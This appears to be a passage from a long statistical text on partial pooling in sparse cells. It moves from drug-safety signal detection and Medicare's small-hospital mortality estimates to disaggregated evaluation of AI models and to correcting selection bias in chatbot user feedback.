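The same caution delays the alarm about a drug that is dangerous. If the rarely used drug receives one report every six months, its lower bound passes 2 at the fourth report, 18 months after the first. Weaker effects take much longer to flag, and a pair reported at three times the expected rate needs a little over 30 reports to reach the threshold. A popular drug might collect those within months, but at this drug's rate of use they would take about a century.

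Shrinkage causes only part of the delay. By the second report, the model already gives a 73% probability that the true ratio exceeds 2, but the alarm rule requires 95%. Lowering the threshold to 70% would trigger the alarm a year earlier, but it would also raise the number of false alarms in the million harmless cells from about 20 to about 1,200. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous drug than to investigate a safe one, which can't be determined from the reports.

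A low score doesn't remove a report from the database, so a reviewer can still read and act on it. This matters most for reactions that rarely occur without a drug, because one well-documented case may be convincing.

The model gives every pair the same prior, so a new drug from a family known to damage the liver gets no higher starting estimate for liver failure than any other drug. A cell-level predictor such as drug family would address this. The ratios also reflect how often harm is reported rather than how often it occurs. News coverage of a suspected reaction can greatly increase reports of it, and shrinkage does not correct this bias, which grows with the count.

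### Medicare's estimates for small hospitals

Hospital death rates are prone to the same false alarms as drug reports. In *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) examined the death rates of 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper had named the best and worst performers. Chance made the rates vary more among small trusts than among large ones, as with the radon averages of Minnesota counties.

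Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, used partial pooling to avoid such false alarms on its website Hospital Compare. For heart attacks, the site estimated the share of patients who die within 30 days of admission. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, write the model as

$$\text{logit}(p_{hj}) = \alpha_h + x_{hj}'\beta, \qquad \alpha_h \sim N(\mu,\sigma^2),$$

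where $p_{hj}$ is the probability that patient $j$ in hospital $h$ dies, $x_{hj}$ describes the patient's age and medical history, and $\alpha_h$ is the hospital's own effect. Every hospital effect comes from the same bell curve. A hospital with few patients therefore ends up near $\mu$, the average for all hospitals, whatever its size.

Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012) report in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* that the median hospital treated 15 Medicare heart-attack patients in 2006, and that a quarter treated fewer than five. The Hospital Compare website described most hospitals as no different from the national average. In Hospital Compare data from 2014 to 2018, *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings* counted only 52 statistical outliers for heart-attack mortality among 2,231 hospitals.

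Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) tested whether this was true of small hospitals, using Medicare records of 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. They compared the model's estimated death rates with the rates observed among hospitals of similar size. For small hospitals, the model's average was significantly lower than the actual death rate, because the model had pulled their estimates towards the national average even though small hospitals as a group had higher mortality.

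The records of individual hospitals would not have revealed the error. Suppose, for example, that mortality is 15% nationally but averages 20% at small hospitals, which treat ten patients each. In the model, all hospitals vary around 15% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A small hospital's own data then get a weight of about 5%, so its estimate averages 15.3%. Three or more deaths among ten patients would occur 32% of the time if the true rate were 20% and 18% of the time if it were 15%, so one hospital's record is weak evidence for either rate. But 1,000 such hospitals would have about 2,000 deaths among their 10,000 patients, while the model's estimates would imply about 1,530. Chance would normally account for a gap of only about 40.

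George and colleagues, including Silber and Rosenbaum, ask whether the model's reassuring estimates are "a discovery or an assumption." They conclude that the estimates are mistaken, because the combined records of small hospitals contradict them. Their data were newer and more extensive, covering 377,615 patients at 4,289 hospitals from July 2009 to December 2011. Chicago Booth's *How Health-Insurance Subsidies Can Help Patients and Hospitals* reports that mortality in these data was 28% at small hospitals and 12% at large ones.

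Sicker patients could account for some of the extra deaths at small hospitals. Hospital Compare's model attributed nearly all of them to the patients because it had no way to link the hospitals' own effects to their size. Fitting a model that allows such a link would test whether that attribution was right.

### Pulling each hospital towards the average for its size

Silber and colleagues proposed adding the number of heart-attack patients a hospital treats, its volume, to the model. Volume is a cell-level predictor, like a state's past vote in an opinion model. When they added it, the predictions improved significantly. The simplest version that George and colleagues fitted replaces the common average $\mu$ with

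$$\mu_h = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \log(\text{volume}_h + 1).$$

If volume made no difference, $\gamma_1$ would be close to zero and the new model would reduce to the old one. The estimate was −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096. Each doubling of volume is associated with about 7% lower odds of death for patients with the same recorded risk factors. A patient with a 12% risk of death at a hospital with 1,000 cases over three years would have about an 18% risk at an average hospital with ten.

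A more flexible version also let the variance of the hospital effects depend on volume. The estimated variance was about three times as large among the smallest hospitals as among those with 1,000 cases. Hospital Compare's model assumed that small hospitals varied no more than large ones, so it shrank their estimates too much, as well as towards the wrong value.

Dimick (2009) had similarly combined each hospital's own surgical mortality with the mortality predicted from its volume. Ash and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the combination predicts surgical deaths well.

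The table shows what the change can achieve by giving the average estimate under each method for three of the hypothetical hospitals with ten patients each.

| True mortality | Estimate when pulled towards the national average of 15% | Estimate when pulled towards the small-hospital average of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 15.0% | 19.7% |
| 20% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| 25% | 15.5% | 20.3% |

The new target corrects the estimate for the typical small hospital and halves the error for the worst one, but it makes a good small hospital look nearly 5 points worse than it is. With either target, the three estimates differ by only about half a point, although the true rates differ by ten points. A patient couldn't use them to tell a good small hospital from a bad one.

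### The statisticians' reply

A committee of six statisticians, Ash and colleagues, answered this criticism in 2012 in a report that Medicare had commissioned on its methods. They defended shrinkage itself. A hospital that admitted two heart-attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, yet its true rate almost certainly lies between 5% and 25%, so publishing the observed rate would be a mistake. They largely accepted that it was an open question which value the estimates should be pulled toward. They made it a top priority for Medicare to evaluate targets that depend on hospital characteristics, but they neither endorsed nor rejected the use of volume, for three reasons.

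They worried that pulling small hospitals towards a poor average would be unfair to those that perform well. The table above shows that this would happen. But the old target was also unfair to patients of the worse small hospitals and to larger hospitals that looked no better than them. The committee suggested adding other characteristics that might identify the good small hospitals. George and colleagues later added the numbers of nurses and trainee doctors per bed and whether a hospital could perform procedures such as inserting a stent, which improved the predictions further.

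They also pointed out that low volume may result from poor care as well as cause it, if patients avoid a hospital with a bad reputation. This would be a serious objection to a claim that treating more patients makes a hospital safer, but it is a weaker objection to using volume for prediction, since a hospital that patients avoid for good reason still has high mortality. The committee considered volume from earlier years less of a problem, and preferred the number of beds, which does not depend on recent results. George and colleagues checked bed numbers from 2008, before their patients were admitted, and still found a strong association with mortality.

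The remaining reason, which is harder to answer, is that patients at small hospitals may be sicker in ways that Medicare's records do not capture. If so, a target based on volume would penalize those hospitals for their patients' condition. Using the number of beds instead would not help, because small hospitals have few beds as well as few patients. More records of the same kind cannot resolve the doubt, because they would lack the same information about the patients.

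Much of the disagreement comes from two different uses of the estimates. The committee had to judge how a hospital performed with the patients it treated, and it set aside the question of which hospital a patient should choose. A patient choosing a hospital wants the best prediction, which should use volume and anything else that helps. A hospital under review can reasonably object when its rating depends mostly on other hospitals' patients. The patient's question is the relevant one for someone looking for danger, as long as a high estimate leads to an investigation before any penalty.

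The committee also recommended that Medicare report exceedance probabilities to make the uncertainty clearer, but these would not correct for a wrong shrinkage target. In the hypothetical example, Hospital Compare's model would give a typical small hospital only about a 5% probability of having mortality above 20%, although about half of such hospitals do.

### When sparse cells are also dangerous

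The two systems differ in whether having little data goes together with being dangerous. The partial pooling formula from the radon example makes the consequence exact. A cell whose own data get weight $w_j$ has an estimate that is too low, on average, by $(1-w_j)(\theta_j-\mu)$, where $\theta_j$ is its true rate and $\mu$ is the target. Averaging over all the cells gives

$$\text{average underestimate} = \text{Cov}(1-w_j,\ \theta_j) + (1-\bar w)(\bar\theta-\mu),$$

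where the bars mark averages across cells. The covariance measures whether the cells that shrink most also tend to have higher true rates.

If sparseness and danger are unrelated, the covariance is zero. When the target is also the average of the true rates, the underestimates for dangerous cells cancel the overestimates for safe ones. Estimates for individual dangerous cells are still too low, but the average across the sparse cells is not. If sparse cells tend to be more dangerous, the errors no longer cancel and that average is too low. The second term can lower it further, because the target depends mostly on the cells with plenty of data, which are safer in this case.

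Shrinkage hides a high failure rate more in a small cell than in a large one. In the hypothetical example, a hospital with 1,000 patients and a true mortality of 20% would get an estimate of about 19.2%, even with the national target. A hospital with ten patients and the same mortality would get 15.3%. A model that pulls every cell towards one average therefore works worst when the cells with the least data have the highest true rates.

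The link between sparseness and danger extends beyond heart attacks. According to *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020), low-volume hospitals often perform aortic valve replacements, and deaths after that operation are strongly associated with volume. The Minnesota counties with few radon measurements also tended to have higher radon. DuMouchel's prior does not depend on a cell's expected count, so the shrinker would underestimate the ratios for rarely used drugs if those drugs tended to have more true reactions.

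An AI system could easily show the same pattern. A language with few speakers online has little training text, which may raise the failure rate, and few conversations, which makes the cell sparse. A regression that omitted the amount of training text, or a close proxy for it, would then pull the estimates for these languages towards the rate in English.

An analyst can check whether a model pulls sparse cells toward too low a rate, even without being able to verify any single cell. George and colleagues fitted their models to the first two years of data and used them to predict deaths in the next six months. They then combined the predictions for groups of hospitals and compared them with the outcomes of matched patients at those hospitals. Similarly, an analyst of AI failures could add up the predicted failures in all cells with fewer than 20 conversations and compare the total with the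 actual number in new data. A predicted total far below the actual one would show that the model's target for sparse cells was too low.

This check can reveal only a pattern that many sparse cells share. If small hospitals had the same average mortality as large ones, but one had twice the usual rate, the totals would still match almost perfectly. That hospital's estimate would be ordinary, and only more data about its patients or an inspection could show that it was dangerous.

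## AI test scores and user ratings broken down by task and model

An AI system's overall score can hide large differences between tasks and between groups of users. Evaluators therefore often report results for each task or group separately, a practice called disaggregated evaluation. In one of the best-known examples, *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other groups. Dividing results this finely soon produces sparse cells, and researchers have applied partial pooling to them since about 2021.

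### Early work on small groups of patients

Miller and colleagues (2021) proposed a Bayesian regression for AI systems that output a score, such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital. They modelled how the scores vary with patients' attributes and outcomes, then derived each group's error rates from the fitted model. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) modelled the error rates directly, which also works for systems without scores, such as speech recognition.

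Herlihy and colleagues compared the two methods on records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals. The system they tested predicted who would be readmitted within 30 days and referred the 20% of patients at highest risk to a follow-up programme. The researchers divided the patients into 32 cells by race, age and gender. In a test set of 5,000 patients, eight cells had fewer than ten patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. The full data had 73,988 admissions, so the researchers could draw many test sets and compare each estimate with the rate in the full data.

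The regression has a coefficient for every attribute and another for every full combination of attributes. It penalises large coefficients, so the estimates fall between no pooling and complete pooling. Cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty. A cell's estimate can differ from the sum of its attributes' coefficients, but only if the cell's data are strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

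Pooling made the estimates much more accurate, especially in cells with 25 patients or fewer. The new method's intervals were up to 20% narrower than those of the direct estimates and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The intervals from Miller's method were too narrow. Two older formulas that pull every cell towards a common average did about as well as the regression, possibly because the cells were too alike, or too sparse, for the regression's extra detail to help. For three of the six measures, including the share of readmitted patients whom the system had failed to refer, the researchers detected no differences between cells, but they warn that the samples were too small to conclude that the system performed equally well for every group.

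Fogliato and colleagues (2024) applied shrinkage to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for testing AI models. Kawano, Li and Parker point out in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) that Fogliato's group left open how an evaluator should choose between pooling models.

### Nested test results

Test results for language models usually have several layers. An evaluator may make several attempts at each question, the questions belong to benchmarks, and the benchmarks belong to domains such as coding. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a software package for fitting multilevel models to such data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, introduce it with a model that has one term for each layer:

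$$\text{logit}(p_{ijk}) = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + c_{ijk}.$$

Here $p_{ijk}$ is the probability that AI model $i$ correctly answers a question from benchmark $k$ in domain $j$. The terms $a$, $b$ and $c$ are how far the AI model, the domain and the benchmark differ from the layer above. Each set of terms comes from its own normal distribution, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another.

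Ignoring the layers can make an evaluator far too confident. If an evaluator makes $m$ attempts at each of $T$ tasks, the variance of the average success rate $p$ is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{mT}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr],$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time.

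Suppose a model succeeds on half of the 165 tasks. Treating the 1,650 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. But if all ten attempts at a task always have the same result, $\rho$ is 1 and the correct standard error is 3.9 points, because repeated attempts add no information. A nominal 95% interval based on the smaller standard error would then contain the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind only about 46% of the time.

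Luettgau and colleagues handled this by giving each task its own success probability, which fitted the GAIA results better than a model without that variation. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same on two other benchmarks. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied benchmarks for agents that operate apps on a screen and report that intervals computed as if every task were an independent coin flip can miss the true value more than half the time. They resample the data at each layer instead, which widens the intervals without pooling the estimates for different apps. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, similarly separate differences between tasks from random variation between attempts at the same task.

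Modelling the layers gives correct intervals even if the estimates don't borrow strength from one another. HiBayES does both, but its published examples give little evidence about the borrowing because most of their cells are large. In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding, with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%, and at 84% on reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues say that conventional error bars are too narrow, but the conventional bars in their chart show only one standard error. A conventional 95% interval for coding would run from about 44% to 50%, almost the same as the HiBayES interval. In the second example, which compares two AI models on four benchmarks, HiBayES and ordinary significance tests found the same differences.

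The overall score did change. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, because reasoning had five times as many questions as coding, while HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two domains' scores. Neither figure is poststratified. If 90% of a service's requests were about coding and the rest about reasoning, the poststratified accuracy would be 0.9 × 47% + 0.1 × 84% = 51%.

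Luettgau and colleagues also recommend the package for evaluations with fewer than 20 observations, where the model's prior assumptions matter much more. In the first example, the prior makes it almost certain that the standard deviation between domains is below 0.3 on the logit scale, yet coding and reasoning were 1.8 apart. With thousands of questions, the data easily override that assumption. But if the standard deviation were 0.3, the estimate for a domain with 20 questions and an accuracy near 50% would give only about 30% weight to that domain's own data. An evaluator who used this prior for sparse cells could shrink real differences away.

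A follow-up paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares HiBayES with simple intervals and two resampling methods. On the agentic benchmark, HiBayES's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the better resampling method. As with pooled polling estimates, this stability is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

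### Adding an automatic grader

Many tasks have no answer key, so a person or a language model has to judge each response. A language model can grade every response cheaply, but it makes systematic mistakes. Arawjo (2026) shows in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that running significance tests on the raw grades produces too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this risk is highest when the model and the human raters agree almost perfectly.

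A method called prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct the grader. If the labelled responses are a random sample from cell $j$, the estimate is

$$z_j = \bar y_j + \lambda\,(\bar F_j - \bar f_j),$$

where $\bar y_j$ is the average human label, $\bar f_j$ is the grader's average for the same responses, and $\bar F_j$ is its average for all responses in the cell. Suppose users in the sample gave an average rating of 68 out of 100. The grader gives those same responses an average of 74, but gives all the cell's responses an average of 70. The sample probably contains unusually good responses, so the estimate drops to 68 − 4 = 64 if $\lambda$ is 1. A grader that is equally generous to every response does no harm, because its generosity cancels in the subtraction.

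The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1. A tuned version estimates it from the data, so that a poor grader has little influence. With the best value of $\lambda$, the sampling variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ here is the correlation between grades and human labels within the cell. A correlation of 0.4 cuts the variance by 16% but the standard error by only 8%. Apart from a shared value of $\lambda$, the method uses only the cell's own labels and grades, so the result is still a direct estimate and remains noisy in a sparse cell.

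*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that sharing information between cells by assuming the grader makes the same average error everywhere biases the estimates if the errors differ even mildly between tasks. Its method instead uses other tasks to learn how grades translate into human labels, then corrects the result with the target task's own labels. Unlike shrinkage, this doesn't pull an exceptional cell's rate towards the others, so it is safer for dangerous cells. However, its advantage over the tuned method disappears when the relation between grades and labels is linear, and each cell still needs enough labels for the final correction.

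### The Fay–Herriot model

Kawano and colleagues combine the correction with partial pooling. They use a model that Fay and Herriot published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places. It needs only two numbers from each cell, the direct estimate $z_j$ and its sampling variance $d_j$:

$$z_j \sim N(\theta_j,\ d_j), \qquad \theta_j = x_j'\beta + v_j, \qquad v_j \sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

In the first part, the direct estimate equals the true value $\theta_j$ plus random sampling error. In the second, the true value equals a prediction from facts about the cell, $x_j'\beta$, plus a difference $v_j$ that the prediction cannot explain. The final estimate is a weighted average of the direct estimate and the prediction, with a weight of $w_j = \tau^2/(\tau^2+d_j)$ on the direct estimate. This is the same method as for the radon counties, except that each cell shrinks towards its own predicted value.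 Unlike the regressions used for polling, the model uses cell averages rather than individual responses.

Kawano and colleagues call their version prediction-powered smoothing. It uses the grader's scores to improve the direct estimate $z_j$ within each cell, through the correction described above. It also includes the grader's average score $\bar F_j$ as a cell-level predictor in $x_j$, much as a polling model uses a state's past vote.

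An extended version also uses a taxonomy that sorts cells into broader categories. It replaces the single difference $v_j$ with two terms, one shared by every cell in a category and one specific to the cell. If the predictor's estimates are too low for one kind of mathematics question, the shared term raises the estimates for the other kinds too.

### Thirty-four types of task

Kawano and colleagues first tested the methods on 9,324 questions from a public leaderboard. The questions come from five benchmarks and fall into 34 task types. They used Microsoft's phi-4, whose answers to all the questions were on record, so they knew its true accuracy on every task type. They repeatedly drew a random 10% of the questions, about 27 per task type, and estimated the 34 accuracies from each sample alone.

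The questions in this study have known answers, so there was no automatic grader. Kawano and colleagues instead used the results of earlier models, and tried three sources: the answers of a model specialised in mathematics, the answers of a small general-purpose model, and the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered each question correctly. Their correlations with phi-4's results on individual questions were 0.31, 0.33 and 0.61, respectively. The table gives the typical error across task types as the researchers added each part of the method, where 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy.

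| Estimate | Using the mathematics model | Using the general model | Using many earlier models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct estimate from the sample | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Pooled towards a common average | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| With corrected direct estimates | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Pooled towards predicted values | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| With the taxonomy as well | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

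The full method reduced the error from 0.082 to 0.059. Doubling the sample lowered the error of the direct estimate to 0.056, so the evaluator would have needed nearly twice as many questions to match the full method with direct estimates.

Pooling towards a common average barely helped, most likely because the task types differ widely in difficulty. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, a direct estimate with a typical error of 8.2 points would keep about 90% of the weight, and pooling would cut the error only to about 7.8 points. With a predictor that accounted for 80% of the variation between task types, the direct estimate's weight would fall to 65% and the error to about 6.6 points.

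A predictor's quality also depends on how well its average scores track differences between task types. The two single models predicted which questions phi-4 would get right about equally well, but the general model's averages tracked these differences better. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly at following instructions, so its averages were misleading in opposite directions. The taxonomy helped most here because each benchmark's shared term could absorb part of the error.

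The original version of prediction-powered inference, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, raised the error from 0.082 to about 0.105 when its source was a single earlier model. Tuning reduced $\lambda$ to about a third and removed this increase.

### Sixty-three cells of user ratings

The second study used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues treated the data as traffic from a single service that sends each conversation to one of the models. Crossing the 21 models with three types of conversation gave 63 cells. A 10% sample contained about 108 ratings per cell.

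The automatic grader here was gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which predicted the user's rating from each conversation at a total cost of about six dollars. Some estimators also used the response's length, whether it answered the opening message, and whether the user had picked it over the alternatives on screen. The table gives the average error in rating points, with each cell weighted by its share of the responses.

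| Information used | Direct estimate | Pooled towards predicted values | Pooled with the taxonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings only | 2.51 | | |
| Ratings and grader | 2.42 | 2.25 | 1.94 |
| Ratings, grader and response details | 2.15 | 1.53 | 1.72 |

The grader's score had a correlation of 0.40 with individual ratings. Arawjo's rule of thumb would reject it, because its squared correlation is below 0.2. But its average scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the true averages of the 63 cells, because mistakes about individual responses largely cancel when averaged over a thousand responses. So a grader can predict cell averages well even if it is a weak substitute for individual human labels. However, a grader that consistently overlooked one kind of failure would make the affected cell look better than it is, because those mistakes wouldn't cancel.

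The best estimator reduced the error from 2.51 to 1.53, and the response details accounted for much of the improvement. One of these details, whether the user picked the response, is almost a rating in itself, since users gave an average of 81.7 to the responses they picked and 54.1 to the rest. Most services show only one response, so they couldn't record this choice and could expect a smaller improvement.

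Pooling narrowed the intervals most where the direct estimates were least precise. Kawano and colleagues examined one sample closely. In its sparsest quarter of cells, the intervals averaged 15 points wide for the direct estimates, 12 after the correction, and 7 after both the correction and pooling. Across repeated samples, the pooled intervals contained the true averages about 94% of the time.

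Those sparse cells also had the lowest satisfaction. The same combination of little data and poor outcomes caused errors in Medicare's model for small hospitals. The estimator with the narrow intervals largely avoids this problem if the grader's scores and the response details predict the low satisfaction.

### Choosing an estimator without the true answers

The taxonomy improved the estimates when the model used only the grader's scores, but worsened them when the model also used the response details. An evaluator can't tell in advance which version will be best, and normally has no true values to check the estimates against. Kawano and colleagues therefore developed a score that an evaluator can calculate from a single sample.

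The method starts with ordinary cross-validation. The evaluator splits each cell's labels into five parts, fits the estimator to four, and compares its estimate with the average of the fifth. The evaluator repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the squared differences.

The left-out average is very noisy. A fifth of 108 ratings is about 22, and judging from the direct estimate's error, an average of 22 ratings typically misses the truth by about 6 points. Even a perfect estimator would therefore appear to be off by about 6 points. The first correction uses the spread among the five averages to remove this noise. It also accounts for the other four parts tending to be low when one happens to be high.

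Another error remains because all five parts come from the same sample. If that sample happens to be too high, the left-out averages will be too high as well. The comparison then flatters an estimator that follows the sample closely and penalises one that ignores it. For an estimator that gives weight $w_j$ to a plain direct estimate, the final correction adds approximately

$$(2w_j - 1)\,d_j$$

to the cell's score. The direct estimate itself has a weight of 1, so its score rises by the full sampling variance $d_j$. An estimator that ignores the labels has a weight of 0, and its score falls by the same amount. The evaluator then averages the corrected scores over all the cells and picks the estimator with the lowest result.

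Kawano and colleagues compared this score with three alternatives, giving each the same number of labels. The last column shows each procedure's reported error divided by the actual error of the estimator it chose.

| Procedure | Average error of the chosen estimator | Reported error divided by actual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
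| Half the labels kept for checking | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| A fifth of the labels kept for checking | 1.68 | 3.54 |

Ordinary cross-validation chose just as well, because roughly the same noise affects every candidate. The corrections matter when the evaluator also wants to know whether the chosen estimates are accurate enough to use, or whether the test needs more labels. Even a corrected score can be misleading when it comes from a single sample. In the sample that Kawano and colleagues examined closely, the corrected estimate of the best estimator's error was 1.09, but its average error over repeated samples was 1.53.

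### Rare failures and single bad cells

Neither study involved a rare outcome. Kawano and colleagues suggest that pooling may be even more useful for monitoring rare outcomes, because the direct estimates are noisier, but they did not test this. Their finding that pooling towards a common average changes little would probably not hold for rare outcomes. If failure rates average 1%, with a standard deviation of 1 point between cells, and each cell has 27 labels, a cell's own data would get about 21% of the weight and the predicted value would get 79%. A bad predictor would therefore add far more error than it did with the 34 task types.

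The Fay–Herriot model also has trouble with cells that have no observed failures. With 27 labels per cell and a true failure rate of 1%, about 76% of cells would be like this. The usual formula then gives a sampling variance of zero, so $w_j$ becomes 1 and the model estimates a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. Kawano and colleagues left such cells out of their results. In the first study, this removed fewer than one of the 34 task types per sample on average, after they had excluded a task type on which phi-4 made no mistakes. With rare failures, it would remove most of the data. Herlihy and colleagues avoid the problem by pooling all cells to estimate one variance for individual observations. A logistic regression on the individual outcomes, as in MRP, also avoids it.

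Both studies drew their labels at random, but the complaints and flagged conversations that reach a company's reviewers are not a random sample. The studies' true values were also averages over a fixed set of recorded results. The 1,500 people in PRISM gave about 46 ratings each, and one person's ratings tend to be similar. To predict the satisfaction of new users, an evaluator would need to include the user as another level in the model, which would widen the intervals.

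Both studies judged accuracy by averages over cells, which can hide a serious error in one cell. The smallest cell in the second study holds 423 of the 68,371 responses, or 0.6% of the weight. If the best estimator had been off by 20 points on that cell's average, its overall error would have risen from 1.53 to about 2.19, still below the direct estimate's 2.51. If its interval for that cell had missed the true value in every sample, overall coverage would have fallen by at most about 0.6 percentage points. An evaluator using either measure would still have preferred the pooled estimates.

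## User feedback on a deployed language model

A company that runs a chatbot often has only the ratings its users choose to give. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and a popular service can collect hundreds of thousands of clicks. Like the Xbox poll's respondents, the users who click are a large, self-selected sample.

Most users never rate a model's responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used an AI coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of their roughly 36,000 exchanges with the assistant, or 0.6%. Divided evenly among 20 topics, that would be about ten ratings per topic, so the cells would be sparse and the ratings in them self-selected.

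### Weighting by topic

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, start from a method close to MRP. The authors, who work at the networking company Cisco, use software that groups conversations with similar meanings into topics, and each topic becomes a cell. For topic $c$ the company knows the number of conversations $n_c$, the number of ratings $m_c$ and the number of thumbs-up $y_c$. A pooled model then estimates the share of good answers $q_c$:

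$$y_c \sim \text{Binomial}(m_c, q_c), \qquad q_c \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta).$$

The partial pooling here comes from the beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Poststratification then weights each topic by its share of traffic, $n_c/N$.

Poststratification corrects for users rating some topics more often than others. It assumes that, within a topic, users are as likely to rate a good answer as a bad one. If unhappy users are more likely to leave a rating, bad answers are overrepresented in each topic's ratings, and the estimated share of good answers is too low for every topic.

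The Xbox researchers could add past vote to their cells because an exit poll had recorded it. With user feedback, satisfaction with the answer drives people to respond. To add satisfaction to the cells, the company would need to know what share of all users were satisfied, which is the quantity it wants to estimate.

### Different systems with the same ratings

Suppose users have 10,000 conversations about one topic and leave 240 thumbs-up and 360 thumbs-down. Two very different systems could produce these counts.

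| | Good answers | Users who rate a good answer | Users who rate a bad answer | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 80% | 3% | 18% | 240 | 360 |
| System B | 40% | 6% | 6% | 240 | 360 |

System A gives good answers twice as often as System B, but the company's data would be identical. Write $\kappa$ for the response rate after a bad answer divided by the response rate after a good one. Then

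$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} \times \kappa.$$

The ratings can be used to estimate the first factor on the right, but not $\kappa$. With 240 thumbs-up and 360 thumbs-down, the share of good answers is 40% if $\kappa$ is 1, 57% if it is 2 and 80% if it is 6. A hundred times as many conversations would multiply every count by 100, but the ratings still wouldn't show which value of $\kappa$ is correct.

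Each topic therefore has three unknowns (its quality and two response rates) but only two informative counts. An analyst can still estimate quality by assuming that each response rate is the same across topics. Under that assumption, topics that attract more ratings must have worse answers, which is enough to determine each topic's quality. But if some topics attract more ratings for other reasons, the model will wrongly attribute the difference to quality.

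### A test with simulated feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts, each with four AI answers that OpenAI's GPT-4 had graded from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 answers and counted those graded 7 or higher as good, which was 62.5% of them. Then they hid the grades and simulated which users would respond.

The simulation drew each topic's response rate after a good answer at random between 2% and 12%, and its $\kappa$ between 1 and a maximum that was 10 in the main test. Every simulated rating was correct, so a thumbs-up always meant a good answer. About 17% of answers received a rating, far more than in the Google data.

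In the main test, the raw average gave a quality estimate of 26%, which was 36 points too low. The topic-weighted pooled model gave 36%. Pooling did not help, since weighting each topic's raw share of thumbs-up gave 38%. A model with the same two response rates in every topic gave 85%, which was too high. The four models without outside information had errors of 22 to 33 points.

The best model, which Morandi and Viswanathan call "informed", gave 55%. It lets the response rates vary by topic but uses outside knowledge about them. The response rate after a good answer is probably between 4% and 11%, centred on 7%, and the ratio $\kappa$ is probably between 1.4 and 4.6, centred on 2.5. The model uses no outside information about quality.

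The table shows the errors, in percentage points, as the researchers varied the maximum $\kappa$.

| Maximum $\kappa$ | Raw average | Topic-weighted pooled model | Response rates by topic, weak priors | Response rates by topic, outside knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

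The paper's abstract gives a range of 25 to 43 points for the raw average, but the lowest value in its results is 2.5. Topic weighting removed nearly all of the bias when $\kappa$ was 1 in every topic. It failed in the other rows because unhappy users responded more often than others within the same topic.

The informed model's errors stayed between 4 and 13 points but depended on how well the outside knowledge matched the simulation. The assumed response rate of 7% is exactly the average of the simulated range. The errors were smallest in the second and third rows, where the typical simulated $\kappa$ was about 1.7 and 3.2, on either side of the assumed 2.5. In the first and last rows, where the typical values were 1 and 5.5, the model did no better than ignoring the feedback and guessing 50%, which would have been 12.5 points off.

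In 50 repetitions of the main test, the informed model's 95% intervals contained the true quality every time, while the topic-weighted model's never did. But the informed model's intervals were typically about 40 percentage points wide. Its interval in the main test ran from 38% to 72%, too wide to show whether the system usually fails or usually succeeds.

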